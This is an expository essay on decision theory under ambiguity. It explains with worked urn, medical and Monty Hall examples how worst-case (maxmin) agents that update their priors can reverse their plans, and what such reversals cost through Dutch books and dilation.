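# Dynamic consistency of robust agents: how worst-case updating reverses plans and how offset terms restore them

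## Worst-case choice and the demand that plans survive new information

Dynamic consistency requires that a plan ranked best at the start still rank best after each observation it provided for. An agent meets this requirement automatically if it describes its uncertainty with a single probability distribution, maximises expected payoff and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. A robust agent instead uses a set of distributions and judges each plan by the one least favourable to that plan. Such an agent can choose a plan, observe something the plan allowed for, and then prefer to do something else. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, says this conflict with dynamic consistency is probably the biggest conceptual obstacle to using robust models in economics and decision analysis.

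### Why an agent might hold a set of distributions

The usual starting point is a bet on an urn. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the agent chooses among bets that pay 1 or 0 depending on its colour.

| Bet | Pays if black | Pays if red | Pays if yellow | Worst-case value |
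|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, and a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first requires black to be more probable than red, while the second requires red to be more probable than black, because both of its bets pay on yellow.

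The example goes back to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which challenged the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage had derived expected-utility maximisation with personal probabilities. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people neither follow those axioms in such situations nor want to, and that their behaviour is still deliberate and orderly. Savage himself persisted in choices that violated the axioms when Ellsberg presented him with the bets in 1958.

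A set of distributions accommodates the pattern. Hanany and Klibanoff give black probability 1/3, red a probability α between 1/4 and 5/12, and yellow 2/3 − α. The last column of the table lists the lowest expected payoff of each bet over this set. The minimum for the bet on red is at α = 1/4, and the minimum for "black or yellow" is at α = 5/12, where yellow is least likely. In both pairs, the bet that people favour has the higher worst-case expected payoff.

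The facts about the urn allow red any probability from 0 to 2/3, but Hanany and Klibanoff's narrower set has limits of 1/4 and 5/12. These limits can be interpreted using Ellsberg's proposed rule, which takes a weighted average of the payoff expected under a best estimate and the worst expected payoff over everything the facts allow. If the estimate gives the three colours equal probabilities and has weight 3/4, the rule yields the same values as the minimum over the narrower set. A prior set can therefore express how far the agent trusts its best guess, and need not contain every distribution that the agent cannot rule out.

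An agent may also lack an exact model because its environment is too complex to represent, for instance when it contains other agents as complex as itself. Suppose a fair coin produces the first of two binary digits, and a process the agent cannot model produces the second. The agent can represent its beliefs as the set of all joint distributions in which the first digit is 1 with probability 1/2. If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong guess pays 0, a guess about the first digit has worst-case value 1/2, and a definite guess about the second has worst-case value 0. The agent can therefore use what it knows about the first digit without inventing probabilities for the second. The difficulty of modeling such complex environments partly motivates infra-Bayesianism, a theory of robust learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

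### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave worst-case choice over a set of distributions its standard form. Write C for the prior set and E_q[π] for the expected payoff of plan π under the distribution q, with payoffs measured in units of utility. The agent chooses a plan that attains

max over plans π of ( min over q in C of E_q[π] ).

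The set C is closed, so some distribution in it attains the minimum expected payoff. It is also convex, so if it contains two distributions, it contains every weighted average of them. Including these averages doesn't lower the minimum, because the expected payoff under an average of two distributions lies between the expected payoffs under each.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule from axioms about preferences in a theorem published in its final form in 1989. Under the independence axiom of classical expected utility, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where h pays the same in every state of the world, because mixing with other options can provide a hedge. Take an urn of 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio, and a prize of $100 for naming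 the colour drawn. If the agent allows for every ratio, a bet on either colour has a worst-case value of zero (counting utility in dollars). But an agent that tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name wins with probability 1/2 whatever the ratio, so the mixture is worth $50. Under a second axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower. Together with routine conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences follow the maxmin rule for some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all options.

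If the true distribution lies in C, the expected payoff of the chosen plan is at least its worst-case value, and no other plan has a higher worst-case value. The common complaint is that this rule is too pessimistic. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, answer that the worst-case solution often coincides with the ordinary expected-value solution under a maximum-entropy prior, which few people consider pessimistic. This prior is roughly the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts permit. Their answer covers only some problems. A plan's worst-case value depends heavily on the set. For example, the bet on red is worth 1/4 over Hanany and Klibanoff's range and nothing over the full range from 0 to 2/3. The maxmin rule also does not describe the minority of people who prefer bets with unknown odds, whom Ellsberg thought no less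 reasonable.

### Plans, branches and two requirements

So far the agent has chosen once and learned nothing beforehand. Now it makes an observation before it acts. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. A branch is the part of the decision tree that follows one possible observation, and the observation the agent makes rules out the other branches.

Grünwald and Halpern mention a doctor who observes symptoms and then picks a treatment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of every 100 patients, 15 are ill and test positive, 10 are well and test positive, 5 are ill and test negative, and 70 are well and test negative. Treatment is worth 6 whether or not the patient is ill. Waiting is worth 10 if the patient is well and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to treat after a positive test and wait after a negative one, which is worth an average of 0.25 × 6 + 0.70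 × 10 = 8.5 per patient. Always waiting is worth 8, always treating is worth 6, and waiting after a positive test but treating after a negative one is worth 5.5.

Dynamic consistency requires that the doctor still want to treat when a positive result arrives. In Hanany and Klibanoff's formulation, if the agent chose plan g from the feasible plans at the start, then after an observation g must be at least as good as every feasible plan that pays the same as g on the branches the observation rules out. Suppose a gambler spreads a fixed budget over several events. Once one of them has occurred, the gambler would rather have staked everything on it. This wish does not violate dynamic consistency, because the all-in bet would have paid differently from the original plan had another event occurred.

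Usage of "dynamic consistency" varies. Grünwald and Halpern reserve the term for a condition that runs from later preferences to earlier ones: if the agent will prefer one plan to another whatever it observes, it must prefer that plan beforehand. Their "time consistency", which requires the same plans to be optimal before and after the observation, is closer to the sense used here.

Consequentialism, in the decision-theoretic sense rather than the ethical one, constrains only the later choice. After an observation, the agent must ignore the outcomes it would have received on the branches now ruled out. This is appealing because the doctor who sees a positive result has no obvious reason to care how a patient with a negative result would have fared.

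### Why one distribution satisfies both

For a single distribution q, expected payoff is a sum with one term per branch. If two plans π and π′ differ only in what they prescribe after the observation o, every other term cancels:

E_q[π] = sum over observations o of q(o) × E_q[payoff of π | o]

E_q[π] − E_q[π′] = q(o) × ( E_q[payoff of π | o] − E_q[payoff of π′ | o] )

The excluded branches add the same constant to both plans. As long as q(o) is above zero, the difference between the plans therefore has the same sign at the start as it does after o. An agent that conditions q on o by Bayes' rule and ignores everything outside the branch will rank the two plans as it did before. In the doctor's case, the negative branch contributes 7 whether the doctor plans to treat or wait after a positive test. The positive branch contributes 1.5 if the doctor treats and 1 if the doctor waits. Dividing these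 by 0.25, the probability of a positive test, gives 6 and 4, the expected payoffs once the result is known.

Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, for expected-utility agents, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating that is dynamically consistent and does not vary with the set of available options. In the doctor's case, Bayes' rule puts the chance of illness after a positive test at 15/25, or 0.6. A doctor who instead arrived at 0.3 would value waiting at 7 and treatment at 6, and so would drop the plan to treat.

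A minimum of sums does not split in this way. The lowest value of a sum can exceed the sum of the lowest values, because different distributions may be worst for different terms. In the urn example, the worst-case probabilities of red and yellow over Hanany and Klibanoff's set are each 1/4, yet "red or yellow" has a worst-case value of 2/3, since a distribution that gives red less probability gives yellow more. Suppose a payoff of 1 on yellow is added to both the plain bet on black and the plain bet on red. For an expected-value agent, the addition is worth the same in both cases. For the robust agent, it raises the value of the bet on black by 1/4 and the bet on red by 5/12, which reverses their order. Payoffs in one part of the tree thus affect the ranking of options in another, and if the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it bets, this dependence makes its later choice conflict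 with its plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff report earlier results that the conflict is general. Reduction is the condition that an agent cares only about which payoff its choices produce in each state of the world. Under standard assumptions, reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply expected utility with Bayesian updating. Robust choice in full generality therefore requires weakening one of these three conditions.

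Hill disputes the usual way of stating the problem. He argues that dynamic consistency concerns plans, so it should apply to the tree the agent has in mind, which may differ from the one the theorist draws. His example is an investor in a company running drug trials. The theorist may assume that the company will announce whether the drug performed badly and nothing more. If the investor thinks the company may also announce nothing, she is planning for an extra contingency, and her initial preference need not match her preference after any one announcement. This observation is sound and makes some apparent inconsistencies harmless, but it helps less when the agent knows exactly which announcements are possible. For that case, Hill argues that an agent who really accepts the theorist's tree must hold a prior set of a special form that does not generate Ellsberg's pattern. But it seems perfectly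 possible for someone to hear the rules of the urn and still have Ellsberg's preferences.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), subjects chose both before and after a signal in a variation on the three-colour urn. Most of those who were neutral about unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, while most of those who disliked unknown odds violated at least one.

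### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Theorists distinguish several ways for an agent to act when its preferences will change. Suppose the doctor foresees that after a positive test she will be reluctant to treat, for a reason unrelated to probabilities, perhaps because patients plead with her.

A naive agent follows its current preferences at each point without considering how they will change. The doctor adopts the plan worth 8.5, abandons it whenever a test comes back positive, and ends up waiting in every case, which is worth 8.

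A sophisticated agent uses backward induction: it predicts its last choice first, then makes its earlier choices taking the later ones as fixed. The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. The doctor discards every plan she will not carry out and picks the best of the rest. If a colleague offers to treat all the positive cases for her, for a fee of 0.3 per patient tested, she accepts and secures 8.2.

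A resolute agent, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, carries out its original plan even if it would prefer to do otherwise when the time comes. A resolute doctor treats and keeps the full 8.5. Hanany and Klibanoff note that McClennen does not specify how the agent brings its later choices into line with the plan.

### Three quantities called regret

Predictable regret is a loss, measured by the agent's initial worst-case value, that the agent can calculate before it observes anything. The naive doctor's predictable regret is 0.5 per patient, the difference between 8.5 and 8. For a robust agent, the worst-case value is the minimum expected value over the prior set, which is the expected value when the set contains one distribution.

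Hindsight regret compares what the agent received with what it would have received had it known the true state. If the doctor treats a patient who turns out to be well, she gets 6 when waiting would have given her 10, so her hindsight regret is 4. She made no mistake, and her predictable regret is zero. Savage proposed a decision rule that minimises the largest possible hindsight regret, and Gilboa and Schmeidler carefully distinguish it from their own.

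In the theory of repeated decisions, learning regret is the shortfall of a learner's total reward against a stated benchmark over many rounds. For example, a doctor may start without the figures for the test and treat all of her first hundred patients while she collects them. She then falls short of the best plan by an expected 2.5 per patient, or 250 in all, though she may have had no better way to get the figures.

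## How updating every prior separately reverses a plan

The most direct way to revise a set of distributions is prior-by-prior updating, which economists call full Bayesian updating. It applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the prior set and keeps all the results. The agent then applies the maxmin rule again, this time to the updated set. When the set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, which preserves plans, but with a larger set it can reverse a plan even in a problem as small as a bet on one ball.

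### The urn with an announcement

Hanany and Klibanoff add an announcement to their version of Ellsberg's urn. As before, each of the agent's priors assigns probability 1/3 to black, α to red and 2/3 − α to yellow, with α anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent receives a fixed payment, which is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other.

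In the version where yellow pays 1, a plan to bet on red is the same as the earlier bet on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case value of 2/3. A plan to bet on black is the same as the bet on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of 7/12. So the agent plans to bet on red.

The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow. A prior with parameter α gave this announcement probability 1/3 + α, so by Bayes' rule the chance of red is now α / (1/3 + α) and the chance of black is (1/3) / (1/3 + α). As α increases from 1/4 to 5/12, the chance of red rises from 3/7 to 5/9 and the chance of black falls from 4/7 to 4/9.

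| Expected payoff when yellow pays 1 | α = 1/4 | α = 5/12 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to bet on red, at the start | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Plan to bet on black, at the start | 3/4 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Bet on red, after "not yellow" | 3/7 | 5/9 | 3/7 |
| Bet on black, after "not yellow" | 4/7 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Black now has the better worst case, by a margin of 1/63, so the agent switches. It ends up carrying out the plan worth 7/12 when it could have carried out the one worth 2/3, so its predictable regret is 1/12. The agent could have worked out the switch before anyone drew a ball, because it knew both possible announcements and its own way of updating. With a wider prior set, where α can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the same calculation gives a larger loss of 1/3. In the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent prefers black both at the start (1/3 against 1/4) and after the announcement,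 so it keeps its plan.

The agent might hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black. After the announcement, this looks better than either bet because the coin wins with probability 1/2 whatever the value of α. But a plan to choose red with probability p has an initial worst-case value of (7 + p)/12, so any chance of choosing black lowers the plan's value. The coin toss is initially worth 5/8, which is 1/24 less than the original plan. This loss is half as large as the loss from switching to black outright. In the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent again prefers the coin after the announcement, although the plan to toss it is initially worth 7/24 and the plan to bet on black is worth 1/3. Randomising therefore creates a loss of 1/24 in that version.

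### Why the worst prior changes

At the start, the agent judges a plan by a single prior over the whole tree. A prior that puts less probability on red puts that much more on yellow, so the payment on yellow exactly hedges the bet on red.

After the announcement, the agent looks for the worst prior again, counting only the payoffs on the branch it has reached. For red, the worst prior is now the one with α = 1/4. Before the announcement, this prior also made the payment on yellow most likely, but that payment no longer counts.

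Suppose the agent valued the plan at the start in a way that agreed with its later judgement. It would combine the worst chance of red after "not yellow", 3/7, with the lowest probability of yellow, 1/4. The plan to bet on red would then be worth 3/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 = 4/7, slightly less than the 7/12 for black, so the agent would prefer black both at the start and later. But this combination gives black a probability of 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, and the agent knows that only a third of the balls are black. The later preference for black corresponds to a distribution that the agent had ruled out from the start.

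Prior-by-prior updating also discards how well each prior predicted the observation. Suppose prior p gave the observation probability 0.5 and prior q gave it 0.01. After the observation, action A has an expected payoff of 8 under p and 0 under q, and action B has 4 under both. Any other observation leads to a payoff of 10. A plan to take A is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 under p and 9.9 under q. A plan to take B is worth 7 under p and 9.94 under q. The agent therefore plans A, with a worst case of 9 against 7. The choice changes the expected payoff under q by only 0.04, because q makes the observation so improbable. Conditioning removes this difference in weight by rescaling both distributions to total probability 1. A now has a worst case of 0 and B of 4, so the agent switches to B, even though B's worst case was 2 lower than A's before the observation.

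Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, nevertheless give a principled defence of prior-by-prior updating, based on two preference relations. The first ranks one option above another only when all the priors agree. Faro and Lefort require this relation to be dynamically consistent, and prior-by-prior updating makes it so, since each prior is updated as an ordinary Bayesian would update it. The second relation describes what the agent does when it must choose even though the priors disagree. Here they require the agent to be cautious, taking a sure payoff unless every prior favours the uncertain option. Together with some routine conditions, these requirements lead to the maxmin rule over the updated priors.

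In the urn, black is the better bet under priors with α below 1/3, and red is better under priors with α above 1/3. The switch to black therefore doesn't reverse a preference that holds under every prior, and Faro and Lefort argue that such an agent need not be dynamically consistent. This is a fair reply to the charge that the agent contradicts its firm beliefs, but the agent still loses 1/12 by the same worst-case criterion that it uses to justify the switch.

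### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by treating the maxmin rule as the agent's strategy in a game against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the prior set and loses whatever the agent gains. The bookie moves at one of two points, depending on the rules of the game.

In one game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the observation. Chance draws the observation from that distribution, both players see it, and the agent acts. Chance then draws the outcome from the same distribution, conditional on the observation. In the other game, the bookie picks after both players see the observation, and he may pick any distribution in the set that gave it a positive probability.

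Grünwald and Halpern prove that both games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The agent's equilibrium strategy is a plan with the highest worst-case value at the start if the bookie moves early, and the maxmin choice after updating every prior separately if he moves late. Each strategy is optimal in its own game, and on this view the apparent inconsistency comes from planning for one game and then playing the other.

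In the urn example, suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent bets on red. An early bookie gains nothing by lowering α, because he pays out on yellow balls whatever he saves on red ones. A late bookie already knows he owes nothing on yellow, so he sets α to 1/4. The coin toss is the agent's best protection against the late bookie, but it is a mistake against the early one, who can respond with α = 5/12 and hold the agent to 5/8. The observation informs the late bookie as well as the agent, and it may help the bookie more.

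Grünwald and Halpern add that most agents face no bookie and just do not know which distribution in the set is correct. This seems to favour the first game for problems like the urn, because someone filled the urn before the draw and the announcement does not change its contents. The second game better fits an environment that can react to what the agent sees, such as one with an opponent who watches the same signals.

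Lim (2026) draws the same distinction for statisticians in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, with an imaginary opponent called Nature as the bookie. In Lim's example, a policy had an effect of −2 or +2 in a study population, with equal probability. Its effect in the target population may differ from this by up to 1, but the decision maker believes the effect there is zero on average. The expected effect in the target population is therefore −t if the study effect was negative and +t if it was positive, for some t between 1 and 3. A signal gives the correct sign of the study effect with probability 3/4.

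Suppose the decision maker must either approve the policy whatever the signal or reject it whatever the signal. Rejection is worth 0, and so is approval under every prior. But if Nature can choose t afresh after each signal, it picks t = 3 after a bad one, which makes approval worth −1.5, and t = 1 after a good one, which makes it worth 0.5. Each signal has probability 1/2, so approval is worth −0.5 on average and now looks worse than rejection. No prior in the set gives this figure, because a t of 3 after one signal and 1 after the other contradicts the belief that the average effect is zero. If the signal is right with probability p, the average is −(2p − 1), so a more reliable signal makes the policy look worse. Lim takes the initial valuation as the benchmark and would allow separate valuations after each observation only if recombining the updated distributions adds no beliefs outside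 the prior set.

Grünwald and Halpern show that conditioning gives an optimal plan, whatever the payoffs, if the prior set contains every combination of its probabilities for the observations with its conditional distributions after them. Economists call such a set rectangular. With a rectangular set, the late bookie has no options that the early one lacked. Rectangularity is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a set may contain two distributions, with the outcome certainly 0 under one and certainly 1 under the other, while the observation is an unrelated toss of a fair coin. This set lacks the combination "0 after heads, 1 after tails", yet conditioning on the toss still gives an optimal plan.

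In other problems the best plan ignores the observation. Suppose an agent sees a binary signal and then guesses an outcome that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The relation between signal and outcome is completely unknown, and a correct guess pays 1. The best plan is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which has an expected payoff of 2/3. After either signal, however, the updated probability of 1 can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, a widening that statisticians call dilation. The agent then does best in the worst case by tossing a fair coin to choose its guess. It therefore abandons its plan whatever it sees, and its expected payoff falls to 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is optimal if, for every distribution of outcomes the set allows, the set includes a joint distribution with those same outcome probabilities in which the observation is independent of the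 outcome. The bookie can then always choose a joint distribution that makes the signal useless.

Ignoring the announcement would also work in the urn, because the agent would still count the payment on yellow, but it doesn't work in general. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who never reveals the car, opens door 2 or door 3. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when the car is behind door 1. The car is worth 1, and switching to a goat loses a small amount ε.

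The best plan is always to switch, which is worth (2 − ε)/3, but neither ignoring the opened door nor conditioning every prior on it leads to that plan. A contestant who ignores the opened door still gives every door probability 1/3, and stays with door 1 to avoid the cost. A contestant who conditions every prior finds that the probability of the car being behind door 1 lies between 0 and 1/2. The maxmin choice is then to switch with probability 1/(2 + ε), just under a half, which is worth only about 1/2 at the start.

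### Letting the observation eliminate priors

An agent that treats all its priors equally may also learn nothing from data. Suppose the prior set contains every distribution over an unknown quantity, and the data are possible under every value of it. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that updating each prior separately then returns the same set. For instance, a prior that puts all its probability on one value still does so after any data. This matters in practice because the standard worst-case rules of statistics implicitly use such a set. Lim and Park consider people who adopt a rule in advance and then want to depart from it, such as a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet them.

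An obvious remedy is to let the observation count against the priors that made it improbable. Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1993, goes furthest in this direction. It conditions only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability and drops the rest. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise. The agent keeps a prior if the probability it gave to the observed event E is at least some fraction ρ of the highest probability that any prior gave it:

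updated set = { q(· | E) : q in C and q(E) ≥ ρ × max over q′ in C of q′(E) }

With ρ = 0 this is prior-by-prior updating, and with ρ = 1 it is maximum-likelihood updating. Kovach illustrates the difference with a saver who consults three experts about the economy and then learns that it is not growing. The experts had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Prior-by-prior updating keeps all three experts, although the first one's forecast was poor. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the third, although the second one's forecast was nearly as good. A threshold of ρ = 0.6, for example, drops only the first.

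Rules of this kind work well in the example of actions A and B, where one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and the other gave it 0.01. A threshold of 0.04 is enough to make the agent stay with A, even if the set also contains all the weighted averages of the two distributions.

After "not yellow", the version of the urn problem that pays 1 on yellow and the version that pays nothing are the same problem, with the same two bets on the same two colours. A rule that depends only on the priors and the announcement must therefore give the same bet in both, so it cannot preserve both of the agent's plans, which were to bet on red in the first version and black in the second. Maximum-likelihood updating, for example, keeps only the prior with α = 5/12, under which red has probability 5/9 and black 4/9, so the agent bets on red in both versions. This preserves the plan where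 yellow pays 1 and reverses it where yellow pays nothing, again for a loss of 1/12.

Partial Bayesian updating changes which version has the plan reversal, but doesn't remove it from both. Any threshold up to 7/9 keeps every prior. The agent bets on black in both versions if the threshold is below 4/5, and on red in both if it is above. At exactly 4/5 the two bets tie, with a worst case of 4/9 each, so the agent has no reason to abandon either plan. But tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 1/2, which beats both bets. An agent that can randomise therefore reverses its plan in at least one version at every threshold.

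A plan can reverse even when every prior gives the observed signal the same likelihood. Suppose the agent that guesses an outcome after a signal of unknown relevance also knows that the two signals are equally likely. All its priors then give each signal probability 1/2, so a likelihood threshold eliminates none of them. The probability of outcome 1 after a given signal can still be anything from 1/3 to 1. The agent still tosses a coin and loses 1/6, entirely because it chooses the worst prior afresh after each signal.

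Kovach acknowledges that partial Bayesian updating gives up dynamic consistency and defends some reversals as reasonable inference. In his version of the urn, the balls are red, blue and yellow, and the prior set consists of three distributions and their weighted averages:

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

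If a winning bet pays 10 and yellow pays nothing, the worst-case value is 2 for a bet on blue and 1 for a bet on red. The announcement "not yellow" makes the third prior less plausible, and that prior favours blue over red the most. With a threshold of 1/2, red is worth 3 after the announcement and blue is worth 2.5, so the agent switches to red. Prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating would each leave the bets tied.

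Kovach's defence is somewhat persuasive if the agent had not thought about the announcement beforehand. But a plan to bet on blue applied only if the ball was not yellow. When the agent made its initial calculation, it already weighted each prior's odds of blue against red by the probability that prior gave to the ball not being yellow. The later inference therefore uses no information that the agent lacked when it planned.

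Selecting priors by likelihood can have the odd effect of making an agent prefer a bet it knows less about. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) describes two urns, each with one black ball, one white ball and a third that may be either. A fair coin determined the third ball in one urn. For the other, the agent allows every probability. A bet on black is initially worth 1/2 with the coin-toss urn and 1/3 with the other. Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. The bet on the coin-toss urn rises to 5/9. With a likelihood threshold of 4/5, the bet on the other urn rises to 7/12, so the agent now prefers that urn, although the evidence from both was identical. The threshold has removed the even-odds prior, which the agent uses for the coin-toss urn, and left only priors more favourable to black. Heyen stresses that this switch involves no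 dynamic inconsistency and results from the selection of extreme priors. Prior-by-prior updating avoids the switch only because the agent never learns, so the bet on the second urn stays at 1/3 however many black balls are drawn.

The order of the evidence can matter too. Another of Kovach's examples has four possible states, and an agent that uses the maximum-likelihood rule learns that only the first two remain. If it learns this in one step, it gives them equal probability. If it rules out the fourth state and then the third, it gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The first piece of evidence eliminates priors that the agent would have needed to interpret the second, a defect that prior-by-prior updating does not have.

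A simpler rule for the dynamic urn gives black and red probability 1/2 each after "not yellow". The two bets and the coin toss then all tie, so the agent can carry out either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this rule fails when they add a third option, which pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. At the start this option is worth less than the planned bet in both versions, so the plans do not change. After the announcement, an agent with even odds values it at 19/36 and each of the bets at 1/2, so it abandons both plans. To keep them, its updated priors must give black at least 19/36 in the version where yellow pays nothing, and at most 17/36 in the version where yellow pays 1. More generally, Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if a maxmin agent updates to a new set of distributions by a rule that ignores which options were available, the rule violates dynamic consistency in some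 problem, even if it takes account of the plan the agent chose.

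## What the reversal costs: sure losses and unwanted information

With the right sequence of offers, the urn agent's switch from red to black leaves it poorer whatever the colour of the ball. A defender of prior-by-prior updating might dismiss the agent's loss of 1/12 without such offers, because that is a loss by the agent's own worst-case measure, and the agent may still see a black ball and win.

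### A loss whatever the colour

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow. Before the announcement, a trader offers to exchange it for a ticket on "red or yellow" for a fee of 0.05. If the announcement is "not yellow", the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.01.

| Offer | Worst case if the agent refuses | Worst case if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement: pay 0.05 for "red or yellow" | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 | 2/3 − 0.05 ≈ 0.617 |
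| After "not yellow": pay 0.01 to swap back | 3/7 − 0.05 ≈ 0.379 | 4/9 − 0.06 ≈ 0.384 |

A naive agent accepts both offers. It ends up with 0.94 if the ball is black, −0.06 if it is red and 0.95 if it is yellow, in which case the second trade never takes place. Its original ticket would have paid 1, 0 and 1, so it loses 0.05 or 0.06 whichever ball is drawn.

The trader takes no risk, whatever α is. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1, and if it isn't, the second exchange undoes the first. The trader could charge almost 1/12 for the first exchange and almost 1/63 for the second, or about 0.099 in all. The agent won't trade again on the same ball, because it now holds the bet it prefers, but the trader can repeat both exchanges with a new urn.

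A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Catonini and Lanzani (2025), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study Dutch books in which a bookmaker offers an agent a new bet after each discovery. For an agent that holds a single probabilistic belief at each point, revising that belief by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies is necessary and sufficient to be safe from bets that can lose it money but never gain it any. A robust agent lacks this protection even though it applies Bayes' rule to each of its priors, because its trades depend on which prior is worst at the time.

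Catonini and Lanzani also note that few people now read Dutch-book arguments literally, as warnings about a bookmaker who has the right bet ready for every contingency. The usual reading is that if such a book is possible, the agent is irrational in some way. On that reading, the agent is no less irrational when such bookmakers are rare.

The agent can suffer a sure loss even without a trader. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) describe an agent that can bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose between black and red after learning whether the ball is yellow. Yellow wins the full prize either way. A naive agent pays the fee because it plans to bet on red, but then switches to black. It has then paid for a bet it could have had for free. If red can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein allow, the agent will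 pay up to a third of the prize. With Hanany and Klibanoff's narrower set of priors, it will pay up to 1/12. Any charge for keeping an option open, such as the extra price of a flexible train ticket, could have this structure even if nobody designed it as a trap.

A sophisticated agent avoids these losses. It foresees that the first exchange would lead to the second and leave it worse off for every colour, so it refuses and keeps "black or yellow". It still does worse than its best plan, which is to accept the first exchange and keep "red or yellow". That plan is worth 0.617 at the trader's price, but the agent settles for 0.583 because it cannot trust itself to keep the better ticket.

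### When every possible answer is bad news

Information can do more damage when every possible answer widens the agent's range of probabilities. This effect is called dilation, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision from conditioning. They had characterised the sets of probabilities prone to it in a 1993 paper.

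As an illustration, take a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. Let A be an event about which the agent knows nothing, so that its probability a can be anything from 0 to 1 (for example, that a card sealed in an envelope is red). The coin is independent of A. Someone who has seen both the coin and the card tells the agent whether they match, where a match means either heads with A or tails without A. For each value of a:

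P(match) = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

P(heads | match) = (½ × a) / ½ = a

P(heads | no match) = (½ × (1 − a)) / ½ = 1 − a

Before the answer, the ticket is worth 1/2 under every prior. After either answer, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, so the ticket's worst-case value is 0 and the agent will sell it for 0.01. A trader could sell a naive agent the ticket for 0.49 beforehand and buy it back for 0.01 afterwards. The agent would lose 0.48 for certain, and the trader would not need to know the answer in advance.

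A sophisticated agent that expected all this would refuse to buy the ticket. But if it already owned the ticket and could neither sell it early nor avoid hearing the answer, it would also sell it for 0.01, because foresight doesn't change what it will prefer once it hears the answer.

The wider range is not in itself a mistake. "Match" means that the coin landed heads exactly if A occurred, so the chance of heads is now the chance of A, which the agent never knew. Under every prior except a = 1/2, the answer is evidence about the coin, but whether it favors heads or tails depends on the prior. With a = 0.9, a match raises the chance of heads to 0.9 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.1, while with a = 0.1 the effects are reversed. Grünwald and Halpern also think that dilation can be quite reasonable and that the trouble comes from combining it with worst-case choice. The agent values the ticket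 using a = 0 after "match" and a = 1 after "no match". No single prior makes the ticket worthless after both answers, because under each prior the two possible values average 1/2.

Groups of such agents can lose even more obviously. If one agent holds the ticket on heads and another holds a ticket on tails, each will sell for 0.01 after the answer, so a buyer who takes both gets a certain payoff of 1 for 0.02. A single agent holding both tickets would refuse to sell either at that price, because together they pay 1 under every prior.

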